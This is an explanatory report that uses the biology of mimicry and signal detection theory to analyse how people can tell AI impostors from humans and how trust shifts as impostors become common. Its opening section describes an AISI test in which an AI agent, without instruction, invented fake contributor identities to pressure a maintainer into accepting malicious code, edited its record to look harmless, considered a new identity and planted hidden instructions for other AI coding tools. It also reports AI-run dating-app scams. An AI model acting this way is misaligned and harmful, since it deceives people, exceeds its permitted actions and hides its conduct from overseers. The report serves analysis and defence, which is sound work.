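# Telling AI agents from humans when impersonation is cheap: what the biology of mimicry predicts

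## What kind of mimicry an AI posing as a person is

In biology, mimicry is a resemblance that benefits an organism because others mistake one thing for another. The English naturalist Henry Walter Bates gave the first clear account of it in 1862, and biologists have since described it in butterflies, fish, birds' eggs, orchids and the scents of ants' nests. AI agents are programs, built on language models, that can write, speak and act online for long stretches without supervision. They hold accounts, answer messages and place phone calls, and people sometimes mistake them for humans. How much the biology helps in telling them apart depends on which kind of mimicry this is, because the kinds work quite differently.

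In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was running a hacking exercise in which agents had open access to the internet. One agent, built on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, where strangers can propose changes to the software. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but according to AISI's *Incident Report*, it looked up the project's maintainers, who approve changes, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to let the code in. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

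This case can't be used to estimate a rate, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt left the agent believing that no legitimate solution existed. Agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were sound. AISI counted 19 out-of-bounds actions in ten of 122 runs with seven models, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world. Still, the structure of the case is clear enough to identify it as mimicry.

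### Original, mimic, receiver

Biologists describe mimicry with three roles. The original is whoever the mimic imitates, in this case the ordinary programmers who offer or vouch for changes to open-source projects. The mimic gains when the receiver mistakes it for the original. The receiver, in this case the maintainer, reads the signal and decides whether to accept or reject the sender. An AI agent is an impostor if a receiver mistakes it for a human, or if it is presented as one without the receiver's knowledge, even if the deception fails.

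Biologists call the original the "model". Cope and McBurney (2024) use the term in this standard way in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, where a mimic takes on the perceived characteristics of a model and so fools a perceiver. This report uses "original" instead because "model" would be confusing when the mimic itself runs on a language model.

Deception in this sense does not require intent. Biologists call a cuckoo's egg deceptive because the host misidentifies it and the cuckoo benefits, so we can leave aside for now what Mythos 5 "meant". The usual definition also requires that the resemblance exists, or persists, because of the mistakes it causes. Two species that look alike because they share an ancestor are therefore not mimics.

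By that standard, much human-sounding AI is not mimicry. Language models write like people because they learned from text that people wrote, so the resemblance is closer to a family likeness. Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Automatons*, point out that until recently only humans used language, so fluent text seems human even when no designer wanted it to. The likeness becomes mimicry when someone keeps or strengthens it because it leads people to mistake the AI for a person, for example by telling a chatbot to make typing errors and deny being a machine. In practice the line is blurry, because a company that never set out to fool anyone may still notice that customers stay longer when they forget they are talking to a machine, and leave the design as it is.

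A butterfly mimic both produces the likeness and benefits from it, but when an AI poses as a person, its operator usually benefits. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) distinguishes the operator who runs an imitating system from the target whose traits it copies and the audience that perceives the result. In the AISI case, even the operator didn't benefit. It was a safety institute, and the imitation caused it a security incident.

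### Butterflies, cleaner fish and cuckoos

Bates noticed in the Amazon that certain butterflies in the white family had the wing shape and colours of an unrelated, gaudy group that birds left alone, apparently because it tasted bad. He concluded that birds avoided the edible butterflies because they mistook them for the inedible ones. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species gains protection by resembling a harmful one. The resemblance can also be in sound. Cope and McBurney mention harmless moths that deter bats by copying the sounds of toxic moths.

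In aggressive mimicry, a harmful species exploits its victim by resembling something harmless or useful. On coral reefs, the cleaner wrasse, a small fish, eats parasites off larger fish, which hold still for it. A blenny with the same stripes and swimming style approaches these larger fish and bites their fins. Brood parasites exploit parental care instead. The common cuckoo lays an egg in a reed warbler's nest, often one that resembles the warbler's own, and the warbler hatches and feeds the chick.

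| Kind | Original | Mimic | Receiver | What the mimic gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batesian mimicry | Bad-tasting butterfly | Edible butterfly | Bird | The bird leaves it alone |
| Aggressive mimicry | Cleaner wrasse | Blenny | Larger reef fish | A bite of fin |
| Brood parasitism | Warbler's egg | Cuckoo's egg | Warbler | A foster parent |
| AI impostor | A human | AI agent, with its operator | Another human | Trust, money, access |

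The important difference between kinds of mimicry is the mistake the mimic needs the receiver to make. A hoverfly in wasp colours benefits when a bird rejects it. The blenny and the cuckoo benefit when the receiver accepts them, and so do the impostors that AI companies have been reporting. Anthropic uncovered a studio in China that ran more than 20 variants of a dating app for American users. The studio presented the apps as fully human, although three in four profiles were AI, according to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists a network of fake dating apps meant to defraud users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers in Cambodia who posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia.

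An AI impostor also seems to be good at gaining trust. In *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, Prada (2026) reported on a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which the scammer builds a relationship before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammer and were more likely to do what it asked.

Some impostors, such as spam accounts, may behave like people so that a platform's filters leave them alone. This looks like Batesian mimicry at first, but their operators evade the filters only to reach someone else.

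The two systems also differ in who is involved. Bates's system has three species, and the bad-tasting butterfly that is imitated has no shared interest with the bird that is fooled. In the warbler's nest, the egg that is imitated and the parent that is fooled belong to the same family, and both lose if the cuckoo succeeds. Humans are in the warbler's position because the people an impostor imitates and the people it fools share an interest in exposing it. The people being imitated can therefore help by changing the signals they give, as some host birds have done by laying eggs with individual markings.

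Although the cuckoo is a good model for the parties involved, the false cleaner is a better model for the transaction between them. A warbler can in principle learn what its own eggs look like and throw out everything else. A reef fish needs cleaning, so it cannot drive off every small striped fish that approaches. Similarly, an open-source maintainer cannot stay safe by trusting nobody, because the project needs some of the proposals that strangers regularly send.

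### What the wasp-coloured fly still teaches

The Batesian case is still worth having, mainly because it makes plain what copies do to a signal. Cope and McBurney give the relation in a line. Let m be a signal, z the fact that the receiver wants to know, and S the event that the signal came from the genuine source. Then

P(z | m) = P(z | m, S) · P(S) + P(z | m, not S) · P(not S)

The receiver's belief after a signal is a weighted average of what it would believe if the signal were genuine and what it would believe if the signal were a copy. If copies carry no information, the second term is P(z), the receiver's belief before the signal, and each additional copy moves the average closer to P(z). Yet as long as some signals are genuine and informative, the receiver has a reason to respond, so the mimic has a reason to copy. Cope and McBurney modelled partners with a common goal, who lose little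 more than a wasted guess when they trust an empty signal. Someone who trusts a scammer can lose their savings, and so has reason to stop responding when a much larger share of signals is still genuine.

This kind of mimicry therefore also harms the originals. A bird that has eaten a few tasty mimics will try more of the bad-tasting butterflies they copy. Similarly, genuine newcomers to a software project and real people on dating apps now face suspicion they did nothing to earn.

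A mimic only has to fool the receiver it is aimed at. Many rove beetles live in ants' nests without being attacked, even though they look very little like ants to humans, because they have the right smell and ants go by smell. Similarly, an impostor may fool people but be easy for software to spot, or the other way round. The receiver can also be another AI. The AISI agent planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI coding tools might read and follow them.

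### Three questions that get confused

Asking whether a message is "real" can mean at least three things, and a safeguard that helps answer one of these questions may be useless for the others.

*Is this a human or an AI?* The fake contributors in the AISI case fail this test. The agent invented them all and did not take the name or face of any real programmer.

*Is this the particular person it claims to be?* This question is much older than AI, since human con artists also pose as specific people. Bukingolts uses "impersonation" only for cases with a target someone could name, whether a celebrity, a private individual or a character that real people created. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, repeats a third-hand story of a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a fabricated video of Mark Carney,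 Canada's prime minister. Proof that a human was behind the video would not have helped the victim, who needed to know whether it was Carney.

An openly artificial assistant that offers to book a table or accept a contract for someone raises only the question of whether it is acting for the person it says it is. Bukingolts describes the honest form as delegation to a digital self, in which operators have a system imitate them. Biology offers little guidance here, since animals do not send agents to act for them.

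These questions can arise together. Miraflor (2026), in *Is TikTok AI Impersonating People Without Consent?*, described a woman who thought she was chatting with a friend on TikTok and found out that an AI had been answering. She was wrong about whether she was talking to a human and about who it was. Who wronged whom depends on a separate question, whether the AI had any authority to speak for the friend. Answering one question can also mislead someone about another. The dating studio hired real people mainly for video calls, so a cautious user who insisted on seeing a face would have seen a human and could easily have concluded that the same person had written the messages.

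### What "cheap" means

People who call AI impersonation cheap may mean any of several costs, one of which is the cost of a single attempt. Marcus says that faking anybody's appearance costs "almost nothing", given enough data, and that users of OpenClaw, an AI agent, can have it phone people and pretend to be human.

Software can also run as many impersonations at once as its operator will pay for, whereas a human swindler can keep up only a limited number of conversations. The AISI agent posed as several contributors when dealing with one maintainer, so it could imitate a group as well as an individual. It also left behind accounts with instructions for reusing them. Later agents found and used these accounts, so part of their disguise was already made.

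The ease of improving a copy is the feature with the least precedent in nature, where a better disguise takes generations of failed ones. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a study in which judges chatted with a person and a machine and had to pick the person. The machines were more convincing when the experimenters instructed them to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants, a change that takes only the time to write a prompt. Copying a particular person also requires a sample, but a short one is enough. Bukingolts dates voice cloning from fifteen seconds of audio to 2020.

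These costs do not all fall at the same time. The dating studio was still paying humans for video calls, which suggests that people were still cheaper or more convincing than AI on live video. The network that OpenAI banned also used both an automated chatbot and people typing prompts by hand.

### Where the comparison breaks

A cuckoo's egg evolves to look more like a warbler's through small changes, each of which has to be useful when it arises, and the cuckoo cannot alter its egg while the warbler is inspecting it. The AISI agent, by contrast, studied its receivers before it made up its identities, and altered its record once someone became suspicious. Predictions from biology that assume mimics cannot quickly change their disguise should therefore carry less weight for AI.

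Timescale is a related problem. Developers can retrain a mimic in months, and operators can re-prompt it in minutes. Human receivers can also adapt much faster than warblers can. A software project, for example, can change its rules for accepting code in an afternoon.

Law has no counterpart in nature, but the companies that build agents and the people who deploy them can be found and fined. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued for accountability in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, saying of agents, "They're created by humans and they're tasked by humans". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute warned in the same article that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind an incident. No human in the AISI case wanted a maintainer deceived, so a law against intending to deceive would have caught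 no one there. A law that held people responsible for what their agents do might have.

Finally, many AI agents are not meant to deceive anybody. Olteanu and colleagues collect systems that imitate humans to stand in for survey respondents, act as practice partners, or draft emails in the user's own voice; one project simulated the attitudes of 1,052 real individuals. In many of these uses, everyone involved knows what the system is. Biology has something close to this mixture of cooperation and deception in the aphid *Paracletus cimiciformis*, which has two wingless forms. Ants protect the round form in return for honeydew. The flat form carries the scent of ant larvae, so the ants take it into their brood chamber, where it feeds on the real larvae. An ant that could recognise the species perfectly would still not know whether it had a partner or a parasite. Similarly, a person who correctly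 works out that they are talking to an AI still doesn't know whether it is there to help or exploit them.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

The demand that the law keep AI agents and humans distinguishable goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's May 2023 essay in *The Atlantic* on what he called counterfeit people. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* preserves long extracts. Dennett argued that anybody could now make artificial people who pass for real in digital settings, and called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He thought they would do enormous damage to trust even if people learned to expose them for a while. Democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, he argued, and counterfeit people could exploit fears and anxieties until that consent meant nothing. Unlike nuclear bombs, he added, these weapons can reproduce. He wanted the law to forbid making counterfeit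 people or passing them on, as it forbids making and passing counterfeit money, and to hold companies liable for any misuse of their products.

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, remarked on how scathing Dennett was about an AI community in which he had many admirers. Readers of Daily Nous asked what makes chatbots counterfeit by Dennett's own standards. He had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to predict what it does, and chatbots do fairly well on that test. One commenter's answer seems right. Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, and an AI could have beliefs of a sort and still be passing itself off as something it is not.

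Marcus revived the demand in 2026 and went further. He wants a US federal law against presenting machine output as human, a ban on copying living people's voices and images without their consent (with exceptions such as obvious parody), and chatbots that never use the first person.

The comparison with money is weak on the question of who applies the identifying mark. Dennett's example of a workable safeguard was the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings that central banks put on genuine banknotes so that photocopiers can detect the notes and block copying. Dennett wanted the mark on the fakes, so the makers of the fakes, or of the tools they use, would have to add it. Marking real people instead would require somebody to issue them credentials.

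## How a receiver decides whom to trust

Most strangers online carry neither a mark nor a credential, so a receiver has to judge them by incidental clues, such as a reply that came too fast or an account with no history. These clues are unreliable, because some humans look suspicious and some impostors don't. Signal detection theory describes how to make the best decisions from such evidence. Engineers developed it for picking messages out of noisy communication channels, and psychologists and biologists later adopted it. The theory predicts that if receivers are bad at telling humans from impostors, a modest rise in the number of impostors can almost eliminate trust in strangers.

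### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a receiver combines everything it notices about a stranger into one suspicion score. Humans' scores follow a bell curve, with most near the average and a few far above or below it. We can set the average human score to 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, to 1. Impostors' scores follow a second bell curve of the same width, centred at a higher score called d′ (pronounced "d-prime").

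The distance d′ is the receiver's sensitivity. At d′ = 2, a receiver who drew a line halfway between the two peaks would misjudge about 16% of humans and 16% of impostors. At d′ = 0.27, the curves nearly coincide, and the halfway line would misjudge about 45% of each, which is little better than guessing. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured a d′ of 0.27 for people trying to pick the human-written answer from a pair in which OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the other. Choosing between two texts is a different task from accepting or rejecting one stranger, so the figure is only an example of poor discrimination here.

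The receiver sets a threshold, accepts every stranger who scores below it and rejects the rest. It makes a mistake when it accepts an impostor or rejects a human, and the share of humans it rejects is its false positive rate. With a lower threshold, it accepts fewer impostors but rejects more humans. It can reduce both kinds of mistake only if d′, the separation between the scores of humans and impostors, is higher.

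### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is and how common impostors are. Suppose a share p of strangers are impostors, and the receiver gains b by accepting a human, loses c by accepting an impostor, and gains and loses nothing by rejecting anyone.

Let f(x) be the height of the human bell curve at score x. The impostors' curve has the same shape but sits d′ further up, so its height at x is f(x − d′). Accepting a stranger with score x pays on average as long as

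(1 − p) · b · f(x) > p · c · f(x − d′)

or, rearranged,

f(x − d′) / f(x) < (1 − p)b / (pc)

The left side compares how typical the score is of impostors with how typical it is of humans. Because f(x) is proportional to e^(−x²/2), the left side equals e^(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the rule. Accept while

x < d′/2 + (1/d′) · ln[(1 − p)b / (pc)]

The first term is the halfway point between the two peaks. The second moves the threshold up if trusting a stranger is beneficial on average, and down if it is harmful. This second term contains 1/d′, so it grows as discrimination gets worse, and a sensible receiver then relies more on what it believed before seeing any evidence. *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* (Sherratt and O'Neill, 2023) uses the same set-up. In its example with equal stakes, the best threshold was three times as far from the halfway point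 when the peaks were one standard deviation apart as when they were three apart.

### Why trust can flip

Take b = 1 and c = 5, so that one accepted impostor cancels out five accepted humans. With the best threshold in each case, the receiver accepts these shares:

| Impostors among strangers | Humans accepted, d′ = 2 | Impostors accepted, d′ = 2 | Humans accepted, d′ = 0.27 | Impostors accepted, d′ = 0.27 |
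|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 37% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 24% | 99% | 98% |
| 15% | 86% | 17% | 73% | 63% |
| 20% | 81% | 13% | 24% | 17% |
| 25% | 77% | 10% | 4% | 2% |

When the share of impostors among strangers rises from 10% to 25%, the receiver with good discrimination accepts 77% of humans instead of 90%, and about 10% of impostors instead of 24%. The receiver with poor discrimination goes from accepting 99% of humans to accepting 4%.

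A receiver with no evidence can only accept everybody or nobody. The average return from accepting everybody is (1 − p)b − pc, which falls to zero at p = b/(b + c), here one in six. The receiver should trust every stranger when the share of impostors is below that level and none when it is above. A receiver with a d′ of 0.27 has slightly more evidence, so it switches slightly less abruptly. The share of humans it accepts drops from 90% to 10% as impostors rise from about 13% to 23% of strangers. At d′ = 2, the share of humans accepted doesn't fall to 10% until impostors make up 95% of strangers.

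The flip comes with little warning. At 10% impostors, the receiver with poor discrimination earns an average of 0.401 per stranger, compared with 0.400 for accepting everybody. It looks trusting and does well, but almost none of its success comes from telling impostors from genuine strangers. At 25% impostors it earns almost nothing, while a receiver with a d′ of 2 still earns about 0.45.

The share of impostors at which people should stop trusting strangers depends on how much they could lose compared with what they could gain. If they cannot tell impostors from honest strangers, someone who could lose fifty times what they could gain should stop when about 2% are impostors, while someone whose possible loss and gain are equal can keep trusting until half are impostors.

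The number of victims is a poor measure of how common impersonation has become. Lynn (2005), in *Learning to avoid aposematic prey*, used signal detection theory to explain how many bad-tasting prey with warning colours birds attack as they learn to avoid them. The usual theories of learning implied that birds would attack a fixed number, or fewer if such prey were common, but in experiments they attacked more when it was common. Lynn showed that the number of mistakes should rise and then fall as bad prey becomes more abundant, because at first birds have more chances to make mistakes, and later they become so strict that they seldom attack at all. The same happens in the example above. At d′ = 2, a receiver who meets 1,000 strangers accepts about 18 impostors if they make up 5% of the total, about 27 at 20%, and about 18 again at 50%. A fall in reported scams could therefore mean that impostors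 have become rarer, or that people have stopped trusting strangers.

It is less certain that real people would flip this sharply. Sherratt and O'Neill had 36 volunteers, mostly biology students, accept or reject 50 grey circles on a screen. Accepting a good circle earned a point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and rejecting either left the score unchanged. The shade hinted at whether a circle was good, but nobody told the volunteers this. They did better than chance but worse than the best threshold would have done. In three of the four versions, the rule that best predicted their choices was to set the threshold halfway between the average shades of the good and bad circles accepted so far.

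A person who follows the halfway rule ignores both p and the stakes, so they never flip. At d′ = 0.27 they would accept about 55% of humans and 45% of impostors however common impostors became, and at 25% impostors they would lose on average. But the halfway rule predicted choices badly in the version of the experiment where most circles were good and the two kinds were hard to tell apart. That version is probably the most like ordinary life online, so the experiment doesn't rule out a flip.

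The set-up also suggests that lost trust may be slow to return, because the volunteers learned what a circle was only if they accepted it. A receiver who rejects 96% of humans has few chances to discover that impostors have become rarer.

### Animals that move the threshold

In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve applied this reasoning to animals that must accept or reject others, such as bees guarding a hive. In his acceptance-threshold models, the best threshold depends on how often the animal meets desirable and undesirable visitors and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Honeybees seem to behave accordingly. When nectar is plentiful and robbery by other colonies matters less, guards let in more nest-mates and more outsiders, as they should if their threshold is looser.

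*The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's. Only 45 had tested a hypothesis derived from his models. About 80% of those found what the models predicted, 11% found it in part and 9% did not. This is decent support, though Reeve co-wrote the review and it did not include a formal meta-analysis.

In one of the failures, paper wasps whose colonies had been taken over by a parasitic wasp accepted more intruders and rejected more nest-mates, although they were predicted to become stricter towards intruders. Moving a threshold cannot increase both kinds of mistake. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may have been manipulating the wasps' ability to recognise one another, which in the terms used here means lowering d′.

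The cuckoo finch, a brood parasite, targets at least 19% of the nests of a small songbird, the tawny-flanked prinia. The female cuckoo finch looks much like the female southern red bishop, a common bird that is harmless to prinias. In a field experiment in southern Zambia, Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues put preserved specimens of both species and both sexes near 15 prinia nests, one at a time (*Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, 2015). The prinias mobbed the two females about equally, and more than they mobbed either male.

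The researchers then showed each of 51 pairs a single specimen and swapped one of the pair's eggs for an egg from another prinia's nest. Of the 17 pairs that saw a female cuckoo finch, 58% rejected the foreign egg, as did 62.5% of the 16 that saw the harmless female bishop. Only 39% of the 18 pairs that saw a male bishop, which looks like neither, rejected it. The groups are small, and the gap between the male and either female amounts to three or four nests per group. It was statistically significant once Feeney and colleagues allowed for how closely the eggs matched in colour. The prinias mostly rejected the eggs that differed more in colour from their own.

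A prinia that has seen a possible parasite therefore seems more likely to reject the same sort of egg, as it should if p has gone up. False alarms can also lead it to reject its own eggs. Two pairs each threw out one of their own by mistake, both after seeing the harmless bishop. Similarly, a software maintainer who has just dealt with a suspicious-looking account might turn away the next few genuine newcomers, even if that account belonged to a real person.

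Feeney and colleagues expected prinias to relax their defenses where parasites were rare. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports that reed warblers at Wicken Fen, England, did so as cuckoos declined. Cuckoos parasitised 24% of nests in 1985 and 1% in 2012. The warblers rejected 31 of 42 model eggs that looked clearly unlike their own in the mid-1980s, but only 11 of 59 in 2012. Their response to well-matched eggs depended on whether they had just seen a cuckoo. In 1985–86 they rejected one of 25 such eggs if no cuckoo had appeared, and nine of 23 if the researchers had first shown them a model cuckoo. By 1997 the model cuckoo made no detectable difference. A warning seems to have much less effect on a receiver's threshold for rejection when the receiver has little reason to expect deception.

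A bird's own experience can have the same effect as a warning. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested grey bushchats in south-western China with blue clay eggs. The birds rejected only one of 18, but of 11 pairs that had first thrown out an obviously foreign white egg, six went on to reject a blue one. Li and colleagues read this as a stricter threshold, though some of the change could be a gain in sensitivity. These pairs met the blue egg later in incubation, when they had had more time to learn what their own eggs looked like, and they may have been inspecting the nest more carefully after finding the white egg.

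Threshold models usually take the overlap between the two curves as given. Sheehan and Reeve (2020) point out in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure* that this is reasonable over short periods, but that the overlap evolves over longer ones.

### When more danger leads to more trust

The threshold formula assumes that rejecting a stranger leaves a receiver no worse off. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, argue that this assumption is often false, and that when it is false, more danger can make a sensible receiver bolder.

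Trimmer and colleagues give the example of an animal that hears a noise while feeding and has to decide whether to run. If it keeps feeding and there is a predator, it dies. Each time step uses one unit of energy and feeding brings in two, so the animal gains one unit overall if it feeds and loses one if it runs. It starves at zero and can breed once it has ten. They calculated how strong a sign of danger should make the animal run at each level of energy reserves. When predators were more common, the animal should wait for a *stronger* sign before running.

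The reason is that an animal that runs has to make up the lost food later, among the same predators. McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, put this into a simpler model without starvation. Let θ be the chance that the animal, using its best strategy, ever gets one unit richer than it is now. If it needs one more unit and feeds safely, it has that unit at once. If it runs, it drops a unit and has to climb two, which it manages with probability θ². Feeding beside a predator leaves it with nothing. The ratio b/c in the threshold formula then becomes

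(1 − θ²) / θ²

The ratio is about 0.23 at θ = 0.9 and about 1.8 at θ = 0.6. More predators lower θ, which raises the ratio and therefore the threshold. They also increase p, which lowers the threshold, but in this model the first effect is larger. The threshold rises because running protects the animal's future, and that future is worth less where predators are common.

The reversal occurs only if running away makes the animal face danger more often later. If running uses no energy, the ordinary prediction holds. The danger must also last, because an animal that expects the predators to leave soon does better to wait. If the animal may die of something else in the meantime, such as disease, it should first become warier and then bolder as predators go from rare to common.

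Suppose the receiver loses a fixed amount k with every rejection. Trusting everyone is then better than rejecting everyone until the share of impostors, p, reaches (b + k)/(b + c). With b = 1 and c = 5, setting k = 1 raises this threshold from one in six to one in three, but more impostors still mean less trust. More impostors could lead to more trust only if the loss from each rejection also grew, and grew fast enough, as impostors became more common.

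Holen and Sherratt (2021) reviewed a wider family of models with repeated encounters, covering prey choice, the search for mates and aggressive mimicry. In these models too, more frequent bad encounters could make receivers either more or less accepting. Receivers became more accepting only if the bad option was worse than the alternatives but still better than nothing.

Suppose someone wants advice from a human, which is worth 10 to them. Advice from an AI is worth 4, and the time and trouble of each new contact subtracts 1. For simplicity, they can always tell which they have found. If half of contacts are AIs, finding a human takes two more tries on average, so holding out is worth 10 − 2 = 8, which is more than 4, and they should turn the AI down. If nine in ten are AIs, finding a human takes ten tries on average, so holding out is worth nothing and they should accept the AI. But if the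 AI is a scammer who would leave them 5 worse off, they should never accept it, because they can always walk away with nothing. As AI agents multiply, people may therefore grow more tolerant of mediocre ones, but they would still have no reason to tolerate harmful ones.

The animal evidence doesn't settle how often the reversal happens. Trimmer and colleagues cite cichlid fish that reacted less to alarm cues after living with high risk, but acknowledge that support for the broader idea is mixed. Cuckoo hosts are a weak test, since throwing out an egg doesn't make a warbler meet more cuckoos. The same problem affects most of the studies in Scharf and colleagues' review. Reeve distinguished guards, which accept or reject whoever turns up, from searchers, which must keep looking if they refuse. More than three-quarters of the 45 tests used his basic guard model, and none used the one for repeated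 searching. Most of the support for the ordinary prediction therefore comes from animals that could refuse without having to keep looking.

People can be in either position. Someone who hangs up on an unknown caller usually loses nothing and can behave like a guard. A freelancer who finds clients among strangers online is closer to the feeding animal. Turning down a doubtful client means less money this month, and the next client will come from the same pool. If impostors become more common and stay common, the freelancer may do best to accept more doubtful clients, especially as savings run low. In Trimmer and colleagues' model, too, the animals with the smallest reserves should take the biggest risks. Such freelancers would still trust strangers but would be cheated more often, and those with the least savings would be cheated most.

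An open-source maintainer, who can turn away any one stranger but not all of them, is somewhere in between. Such receivers can still reduce c, the damage an accepted impostor does. The maintainer can test a stranger's code in isolation before merging it, and the freelancer can ask for payment in advance. With b = 1, cutting c from 5 to 1 raises the share of impostors at which blind trust stops being worthwhile from one in six strangers to one in two, even if receivers get no better at telling impostors from honest strangers.

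## Why imitators stay rare in nature, and what near-zero cost changes

The share of impostors among strangers, p, changes in the long run, although the threshold formula treats it as fixed. As p rises, receivers usually accept fewer strangers, so operators gain less from sending impostors and send fewer. This feedback helps keep mimics scarce in nature, and it should limit AI impostors too. But as each attempt gets cheaper, receivers must become more suspicious before operators stop sending impostors, and they will be just as suspicious of real people.

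### How mimics spoil their own signal

If a reef has many cleaner wrasse and very few of the blennies that imitate them, almost every small striped fish that approaches a larger fish is there to clean it. The larger fish therefore holds still, and a blenny can easily bite it. As blennies multiply, larger fish suffer more bites and start to avoid small striped fish of either kind, so each blenny gets less food. The number of blennies stops rising when imitating a cleaner feeds a blenny no better than other ways of finding food.

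Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, because a strategy works less well as it becomes more common. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* adds that mimics and non-mimics can coexist in one population if they come to do equally well before the mimics take over.

In the signal detection example, too, a receiver with a d′ of 2 accepts 95% of impostors when one stranger in a thousand is an impostor, but under 4% when half are.

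"Rare" is a loose description of mimics in nature. *Why aren't warning signals everywhere?* (Kikuchi, Herberstein and colleagues) cites estimates that 8% of snake species in Europe and the neighbouring regions mimic venomous snakes, while about 26% of snake species in the Americas may take part in coral snake mimicry. These are percentages of species because biologists have few counts of individuals. Neither theory nor experiment yet explains why the two regions differ so much.

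### Snakes, fish and flowers

The best-known field test used snakes. North American coral snakes have bright rings and a deadly bite. Harmless kingsnakes have similar rings, and some live far outside the coral snakes' range. According to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig set out about 1,200 plasticine snakes at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas. Coral snakes lived at 22 of the 40 sites. Each site had ringed replicas, plain brown ones, and ones with the same bright colours in lengthwise stripes. If predators had attacked at random, a third of the attacks would have been on ringed replicas.

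In Arizona, the ringed replicas received about 13% of attacks where coral snakes lived and about 50% where they didn't, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. Accounts of the Carolina results differ. Endeavors gives 65% for North Carolina sites outside the coral snakes' range, while Wong's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics* quotes David Pfennig as saying about 50% outside the range and about 6% inside. On either figure, the rings increased attacks where there were no coral snakes, probably because they made the replicas easy to spot.

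Attacks on ringed replicas also increased gradually as coral snakes became scarcer, which suggests that the snakes' abundance matters as well as their presence. Predator populations seem to have evolved to avoid the rings where doing so saved lives. Individual predators probably hadn't learned to avoid them, since one bite from a coral snake can kill. *Mimics without models* (Pfennig and Mullen, 2010) found that the mimic's range extended beyond the original's in ten of twelve North American cases of butterfly and snake mimicry. The slowness of predator evolution may help explain this.

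*Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect batesian mimicry* tests the effect of relative numbers more directly, using artificial versions of two *Adelpha* butterfly species. In Ecuador, where the original species outnumbers its mimic, both were equally safe from predators. In Costa Rica, where the two are about equally common, predators attacked the mimic more readily.

A copy's quality also matters more when originals are scarce. Harper and Pfennig (2007), in *Mimicry on the edge*, placed 300 replicas in North Carolina, where coral snakes are rare, and 300 in Florida, where they are common. In North Carolina, close copies of a coral snake received 12.5% of attacks on average, rough copies 41% and plain brown snakes 47%, so only the close copies were clearly protected. These shares are based on just 21 attacks, and Florida had only nine, too few to test whether rough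 copies are safe where originals are common. If the same holds for AI, growing suspicion will hurt crude impostors first, at least until their operators improve the disguise.

A coral snake is so dangerous that a few of them can, in principle, protect many kingsnakes. *A Rare Model Limits the Distribution of its More Common Mimic* (Ries and Mullen, 2008) describes a butterfly that is more common than the toxic species it copies. High stakes have the opposite effect with impostors, because the mimic is the dangerous one. A few impostors can make receivers wary of many real people.

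The false cleaner is closer to the AI case. In *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, Cheney and Côté (2005) found that blennies on natural reefs attacked successfully more often where they were rarer relative to cleaner wrasse. The blennies also did better where there were more potential victims, perhaps because each victim met them too rarely to learn.

In *Interactions between fangblennies (Plagiotremus rhinorhynchus) and their potential victims*, Johnson and Hull (2006) doubt that the disguise does much to attract victims. Only 7.4% of the blennies' attacks succeeded on fish posing to be cleaned, compared with 71.6% of surprise attacks. They suggest that looking like a young cleaner mainly lets a blenny hunt where adult cleaners are common. If so, the pattern Cheney and Côté found may have less to do with victims' trust than it seems.

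Two studies of begonias found little or no effect of the mimics' frequency. Male begonia flowers offer pollen, and the female flowers resemble them but offer nothing. *Sensory bias and signal detection trade-offs maintain intersexual floral mimicry* (Russell, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2020) found that inexperienced bumblebees preferred the female flowers at first but quickly learned to avoid them. Changing the mix of flowers made only a marginal difference, both to inexperienced bees and to bees that knew the mix. *Effects of model-mimic frequency on insect visitation and plant reproduction* found that insects, mostly honeybees, seldom visited the female flowers of another begonia, whatever the mix.

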